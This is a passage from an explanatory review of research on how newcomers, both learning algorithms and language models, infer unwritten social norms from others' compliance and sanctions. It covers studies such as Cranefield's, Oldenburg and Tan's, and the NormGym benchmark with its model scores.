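| What the newcomer sees once | If people ignore rules 1% of the time | If people ignore rules 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone returns a tray | 5 to 1 for a rule | 3.8 to 1 for a rule |
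| Someone leaves a tray | 100 to 1 against | 3.3 to 1 against |
| Someone keeps their litter | 1.1 to 1 for a rule | 1.1 to 1 for a rule |
| Someone drops litter | 100 to 1 against | 3.3 to 1 against |

In this example, compliance with the obligation is better evidence of a rule because few people would carry a tray across the room for no reason. People usually comply with a prohibition by doing nothing unusual, which is weak evidence unless the forbidden act was tempting, as with the courier's routes.

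The formula counts violations of prohibitions and obligations equally, but violations of prohibitions are easier to see. Dropping paper happens at a particular moment. Not returning a tray becomes a violation only when the person leaves without returning it, so an observer who looks away before then can't tell whether it occurred. The person may also have tried and failed, like the farmer. Some apparent violations of either kind are exceptions that the community accepts. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposes an algorithm to extract the reasons why a norm doesn't apply in a given context.

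When there are only two options, prohibiting one is equivalent to requiring the other. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of someone who can travel from a to d only through b or c. A ban on going to b after a has the same effect as a duty to go to c, so observing her journeys could not show which norm she is following.

A reproach can turn a violation into evidence for a rule. Cranefield and colleagues assume in their experiments that other agents notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, and that an agent is punished for unrelated reasons on 1% of steps. A reproach after a violation is then 98 times as likely if a rule exists as if none does. If people ignore rules 30% of the time, seeing somebody drop litter and get told off favours a rule by 0.3 × 98, or about 29 to 1. This is much stronger evidence than seeing one person keep their litter. Silence after a violation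 counts against a rule by 50 to 1, on top of the evidence against it from the violation itself. Silence would be much weaker evidence where people rarely confront each other.

### Learning with and without enforcement

Earlier methods used either sanctions or patterns in where agents go as evidence of norms. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, search for sequences of events that tend to come before a sanction, so their method works only if people break rules and get punished. Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi (2013) proposed a method that needs no enforcement. The observer works out which plans could have taken an agent to its goal, then looks for places that some of those plans pass through but agents avoid, and for places that agents always visit. In its simplest form, this method requires everyone to comply. According to Cranefield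 and colleagues, a version that tolerates violations needs too much memory for environments of a realistic size.

Their own method uses both kinds of evidence. They tested it on agents moving through a random network of 35 places with seven norms, such as "never visit this place" or "after this place, go to that one next". After each observation, the learner adopted the rules with the highest odds, usually 18 of them. The table shows the results after 20 observations. The first number in each cell is the share of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and the second is the share of compliant plans that the learner would use.

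| How often agents ignore the norms | Both kinds of evidence | Sanctions only | Avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The older methods inferred so many restrictions that they ruled out nearly everything the agent was allowed to do. The combined method did far better, even when agents ignored the norms and sanctions were the only evidence, but about a third of its plans still broke a norm. In the case with 1% violations, this share hardly changed between the first observation and the twentieth, while the share of compliant plans it would use rose from 43% to 96%, so the learner had mainly found out what it didn't need to avoid. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the norms were written in their own method's notation, which may have put the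 others at a disadvantage.

### Extracting the rules before learning the task

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) propose a much simpler way to learn norms than Kasenberg and Scheutz's formulas and weights. If the learner has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any action it hasn't seen in that state as forbidden. The learner then practises the task using only the obligatory and permitted actions, so it doesn't have to break norms to discover them.

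They tested this in a simulated supermarket with rules including ones against stealing, blocking the exit and bumping into other shoppers. The first task was to fetch a basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, 278 of the 349 squares where the agent had a choice had a single "obligatory" action. A learner with these constraints completed the task nearly every time from the start, whereas an unconstrained one needed around 1,500 practice runs to become reliable. The constrained learner needed less practice partly because it learned from a demonstrator that had itself needed 2,500 practice runs, with a penalty for each violation. Maximum entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the true one but took about 50 hours.

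Most of these obligations are not norms in the usual sense. A shopper who always turns left at the bread shelf may do so because that is the shortest way to the baskets, and Scheutz and Little accept that their learner can't distinguish such a habit from a norm. Its 1,000 demonstrations also came from one agent, and more demonstrations from that agent can't separate its habits from the community's rules, just as thirty trips past the lawn by one person can't. A second shopper who turns right would show that both directions are permitted.

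A second algorithm uses such differences to find more general rules. It compares shoppers with different lists, finds the places they all visit, and records what changes there. It inferred from one trip to buy chicken and another to buy lettuce that shoppers must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. These rules leave out the choice of food, which is up to each shopper, but they still mix the norm of paying with the steps of the task.

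The learner forbids an action until it sees a demonstrator take it. Because the method assumes perfect compliance, a single shoplifter among the demonstrators would lead it to permit leaving without paying. The guarantee against violations also requires every action to have a predictable result. If the learner slips into a state that no demonstrator visited, it forbids every action there and cannot continue.

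### How people settle on a rule together

Sometimes newcomers find no established rule and have to develop one together. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, using a game modelled on two people meeting in a corridor. Two players started at opposite ends of a grid five squares long and three wide, each on the other's goal. They moved at the same time, and each earned a 10-cent bonus if they reached their goals together. To pass each other, they had to be in different rows.

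Ho and colleagues compared two models of how people do this. In the norm-learning model, each player adds the same term to the reward, a weighted sum of features such as "this player is above the row of her goal". Both players infer the weights from their shared history by IRL, as if one agent had moved both pieces. In the best-response model, each player predicts the other's next move from past rounds and chooses the best reply. Suppose they have just passed each other, with the first player in the centre row and the second in the top row. If each expects the other to repeat, the centre and bottom rows are equally good for the first player, and the top and bottom rows are equally good for the second. If both choose at random between their two rows, they collide in the bottom row a quarter of the time.

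The 23 pairs that succeeded in more than half of the 20 rounds reached their goals together in 17.5 rounds on average. Players changed rows in 14% of rounds, close to the norm-learning model's rate and far below the best-response model's. The number of collisions was between those of the two models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out best responders who keep their previous row when they have no reason to change.

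In a second experiment, pairs played ten rounds in one courtyard and then ten in another with a different layout. They carried their rule over, so they hadn't just memorised a sequence of moves. The rules seemed to depend on landmarks, mostly on whether a player was above or below her goal, rather than on where the other player was.

### Rules that the learners create

The players in the corridor first passed each other successfully by chance, when there was no rule about who used which row. They then acted as if there were a rule, which created one, and they benefited from it. The same tendency is the main objection to learners that assume shared norms, because such a learner may infer rules that don't exist and, by obeying them, give others a reason to believe in them.

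Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms survive when agents die and novices replace them. Six agents, two in each role, learned from one another, with three experienced agents present at the start. Lifespans of 50 steps were long enough for the agents to pass on the ban on picking too many apples, since each agent could learn it from the other five. They did not reliably pass on the obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, because a novice could learn a role's duties only from the one other agent in that role. Every ten steps, agents also resampled the rules they obeyed, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which left novices even less to observe.

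In the other experiment, three learners started with no experienced agents and converged on shared norms over 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan present this as a success because nobody had to enforce the norms. A useful norm, the duty for egalitarians to clean the river, was among the most common, appearing in 8 of 13 runs. (The paper prints this as 0.61%, but with 13 runs it must mean 61%.) A ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty was equally common, and a ban on moving while facing east appeared in 6 runs. Oldenburg and Tan call many of these norms "silly" and attribute them to the built-in penalty for violations, which makes agents obey a rule whether or not it is useful.

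Their settings suggest how a silly rule gets started. With 68 candidate rules at 5% each, every agent begins by trying out three or four at random for 15 steps. In the apple example, ten omissions were enough to raise a rule's probability from 5% to above 95%, so when one agent tries out a rule, a second agent watching it can become convinced that the rule is real. The second agent then obeys the rule, and the first counts this as independent evidence, although its own behaviour caused it. The effect is stronger because each learner assumes that everyone else knows the rules, and so treats another beginner's guess as if it came from an expert.

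A newcomer among experienced members can't start this kind of echo so easily, because they already know the rules and don't learn from her. Her false rules mostly restrict her own behaviour. The first experiment doesn't show how many false rules she would adopt in a community without norms. Oldenburg and Tan report a precision of zero for that case, which would be the same whether she adopted one false rule or fifty.

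Oldenburg and Tan expect more beneficial norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which rules they obey, and they cite research suggesting that even pointless rules can help keep a system of norms stable. They also propose adding sanctions, which their experiments left out. If an agent moved while facing east and went unpunished in a community that punishes most violations, everyone who saw it would have strong evidence against the ban.

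## Language models as newcomers: the NormGym test

Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer had a list of 68 candidate rules and a formula for updating the probability of each. A language model joining an unfamiliar group has neither, so it has to work out for itself what the rules might be. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well seven language models do this.

### A café with a hidden rule

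The newcomer enters a café drawn as a grid of 11 rows and 15 columns, with room for 6, 8 or 10 agents including itself. At each step it moves one cell or waits. Its task has two goals, such as going to the counter and then leaving by a particular door. It gains 10 points for each goal, and loses 0.1 for each step and 5 for bumping into another agent. It knows that there may be a social norm and that breaking it would lose 20 points, but it doesn't know what the norm is.

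Forbidden moves are still possible in NormGym. If nobody may leave by the left door, a newcomer who tries that door gets through, and a red cross that everyone can see appears next to it. A wall would stop the newcomer. The newcomer can therefore tell forbidden moves from impossible ones, which the courier's observer couldn't do only from what the courier didn't do. One member of the community doesn't know the norm and takes the shortest route, which makes the difference easier to see.

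NormGym uses arbitrary norms because language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. A model that returned its tray in a restaurant might have learned the custom from its training data rather than from the other diners. But it could not have learned from that data that people in this café may move only on even-numbered turns. Many of the 50 norms are also variants of one another. For example, everyone has to leave by the left door in one community, by the bottom door in another and by the right door in a third, so general knowledge of cafés would not help a model work out which door to use.

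| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step to the right, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

The colours stand for social groups, and every agent belongs to one.

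### Two hundred steps to learn, three hundred tests

The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step, the model sees a picture of the café and a text description of where everyone is. It then chooses an action and writes its best guess at the norm and a number for its confidence. When it finishes its task, it returns with a new one and keeps its memory.

The last guess then stays fixed for the tests. Each norm is tested in three episodes in the café and three in a place the model hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. The total is 300 episodes of up to 100 steps each. In every set of three, the newcomer belongs to each colour once.

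Li and colleagues' main measure is joint success, in which the newcomer reaches both goals and never breaks the norm. Compliance alone would be too easy a test, because a newcomer could comply by standing still. They arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. For example, if the bottom door is forbidden, the newcomer's seat is next to it. A planning program that ignored the norm completed every task but had a joint success rate of zero.

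### How the models did

The three large commercial models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four were smaller models that anyone can download. In the last column, reaching one of the two goals counts as half a success.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new places | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
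| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, better of two networks | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88% | 88% | 100% |

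GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café rose from 44% to 90.7% once it had the norm, so most of its failures came from not inferring the norm.

The models had different strengths. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of the café tests with queuing norms, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms, at 48% to Opus 5's 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a procedure norm. These figures are uncertain because each model went through the learning phase only once per norm. If the three café tests of a norm tend to succeed or fail together, the margin of error on Opus 5's 55.3% is about 14 points, which is larger than its 11-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

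For the human figure, Li and colleagues report the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each one. Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tests, and the figure doesn't show how a typical person would do.

The reinforcement learning programs practised by trial and error for a million steps per norm. They mostly learned to avoid penalties by standing still. They waited on 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they did nothing but wait. With no penalties for violations or collisions, the programs reached nearly every goal in the café but had a joint success rate of only 7% to 9%. Rewarding them for each step towards the goal improved their task success but did not consistently improve joint success.

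Newer models were already available when Li and colleagues submitted the paper on 9 November 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also out by then. Anthropic already offered Claude Opus 5.5 and launched Claude Fable 5.2 on the day of the submission, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims a new high for GPT-6.2 Astra on a science test that includes a related skill, running experiments to infer how a simulated system works. The best current models may therefore do better than 55.3% on NormGym, but nobody seems to have published results for them or a replication of the original results.

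### Whose behaviour the models learned from

To track what the models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every stated belief from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm. Thirty people checked 300 of these scores. They agreed with 70% and disagreed with 14%, though they had seen GPT-5.6 Sol's reasons before answering. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps but hardly improved after that. They were still not fully correct, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it.

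A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule. NormGym marks every violation with a red cross, and none of these moves received one, so any one of them was enough to refute the belief. The model gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself.

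Newcomers need to learn from compliance as well as sanctions, because sanctions often can't settle which rule is in force. Suppose a newcomer sees someone penalised for leaving by the right door. The rule could be that nobody may use that door or that everyone must use the left one, and the penalty fits both equally well. If ten agents then leave by the left door, the second rule explains all ten exits. Under the first rule, they could also have used the bottom door. If each agent was equally likely to choose either door, the probability that all ten would choose the left is about 1 in 1,000.

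Part of the difference between sources of evidence may come from how Li and colleagues measured it. A model that acts on its belief will break the norm mostly when the belief is wrong, so its own violations tend to come when there is the most to correct. The memory they gave the models also favours first-hand experience. It holds the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which the model itself was penalised. Penalties for other agents appear only as red crosses in the current picture, and the model remembers them only if it mentioned them in its reasoning or its belief. The memory design doesn't fully explain the 173 moves, though, because they came at about three per step, so around 30 should have been in the ten-step memory at any time. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own penalties.

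Other artificial agents have learned from sanctions on their peers. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that could see every sanction in their community. Each agent had a component that learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and was motivated to punish in line with the group. The agents developed norms, which were sometimes useful. The language models in NormGym have no separate component for classifying behaviour this way.

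### Copying habits and inventing rules

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) did give language models such a component. Two of the researchers also worked on NormGym. In the paper's experiment, a newcomer model joins two others that debate difficult exam questions. The two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response."

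A newcomer given only a record of earlier debates hardly ever followed the rule, even when it was a leading commercial model. Compliance rose substantially when a separate model studied the other members' messages and edited the newcomer's answer to match. But when individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as inserting a meaningless word, the editing model copied those too. The better a model was at following the rule, the more of these habits it copied.

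Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave the established members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for the answer. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The models kept copying, and the accuracy and compliance of the best one both fell by more than half. In principle, they could have told the habits from the rule, because a habit can't be a condition of taking part if one member takes part without it. The newcomer at the college used the same clue to tell a rule from one walker's dislike of grass.

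Li and colleagues found less copying. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time with six of the norms. It did worse with the other two, which each forbade a door, and in one case it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and giving way. A sanction in NormGym also identifies the exact move that broke the norm, whereas a refusal in the debate doesn't show what was wrong with the message. But a model that copied the pauses could still comply with the real norm and reach its goals, so its success rate doesn't rule out copying.

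The models' final beliefs in the main test also included many rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules that Opus 5 stated, 43% were invented and 29% repeated its instructions. In one community, it correctly described how the queue bent to the left, but also invented an exit route and several areas to avoid. The joint measure penalises invented rules only if they stop the newcomer from reaching its goals or lead it to break the real norm, so a model can succeed with partly false beliefs about the community.

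Group chats have local norms too. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models adapt to these norms when nobody states them.

### What fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, by training it further on examples of the task with 33 of the norms, then tested it in the café on the other 17. They trained a separate version for each family, so the new norms were always variants of familiar ones. The table shows how well the model did with the new norms on each training exercise, and then as a newcomer.

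| Exercise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Joint success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant, efficient action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model's joint success rose from zero before training to 13.7% in the best version, or seven of 51 episodes. Training therefore improved the separate skills much more than it improved learning a norm from scratch. The trained model's beliefs still hardly changed when it watched others comply or be penalised. The model may have been too small to combine the skills, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the result would hold for larger ones.

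### What the test says about inverse reinforcement learning

NormGym is closer to inferring a constraint when the reward is known than to inferring a whole reward function, because the newcomer is already given the rewards for its goals and the penalty for a violation. The models write a sentence stating the norm when the instructions ask for one, but they don't fit a reward or compute how probable the others' moves would be under each possible norm. We therefore can't tell from a correct sentence whether the model used something like IRL, and errors aren't evidence against IRL as a method.

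The comparisons don't include an explicit inference method either. NormGym defines each norm by a formula that specifies which moves it permits. An observer with all 50 formulas could rule out every norm that forbids an unpunished move or fails to explain a red cross. That would probably work well, but the observer would start with a list that the language models didn't have.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities have changing norms, less predictable members and less reliable feedback. In NormGym, the learning phase always includes at least one agent that doesn't know the norm, and every sanction is public, immediate and correct. The test therefore can't show whether a model could infer a prohibition purely from what people never do. In a café where everyone else obeyed the rule, a newcomer would see sanctions only for its own violations. Since the models learned almost nothing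 from watching others comply, they would probably have to break the rule to discover it.
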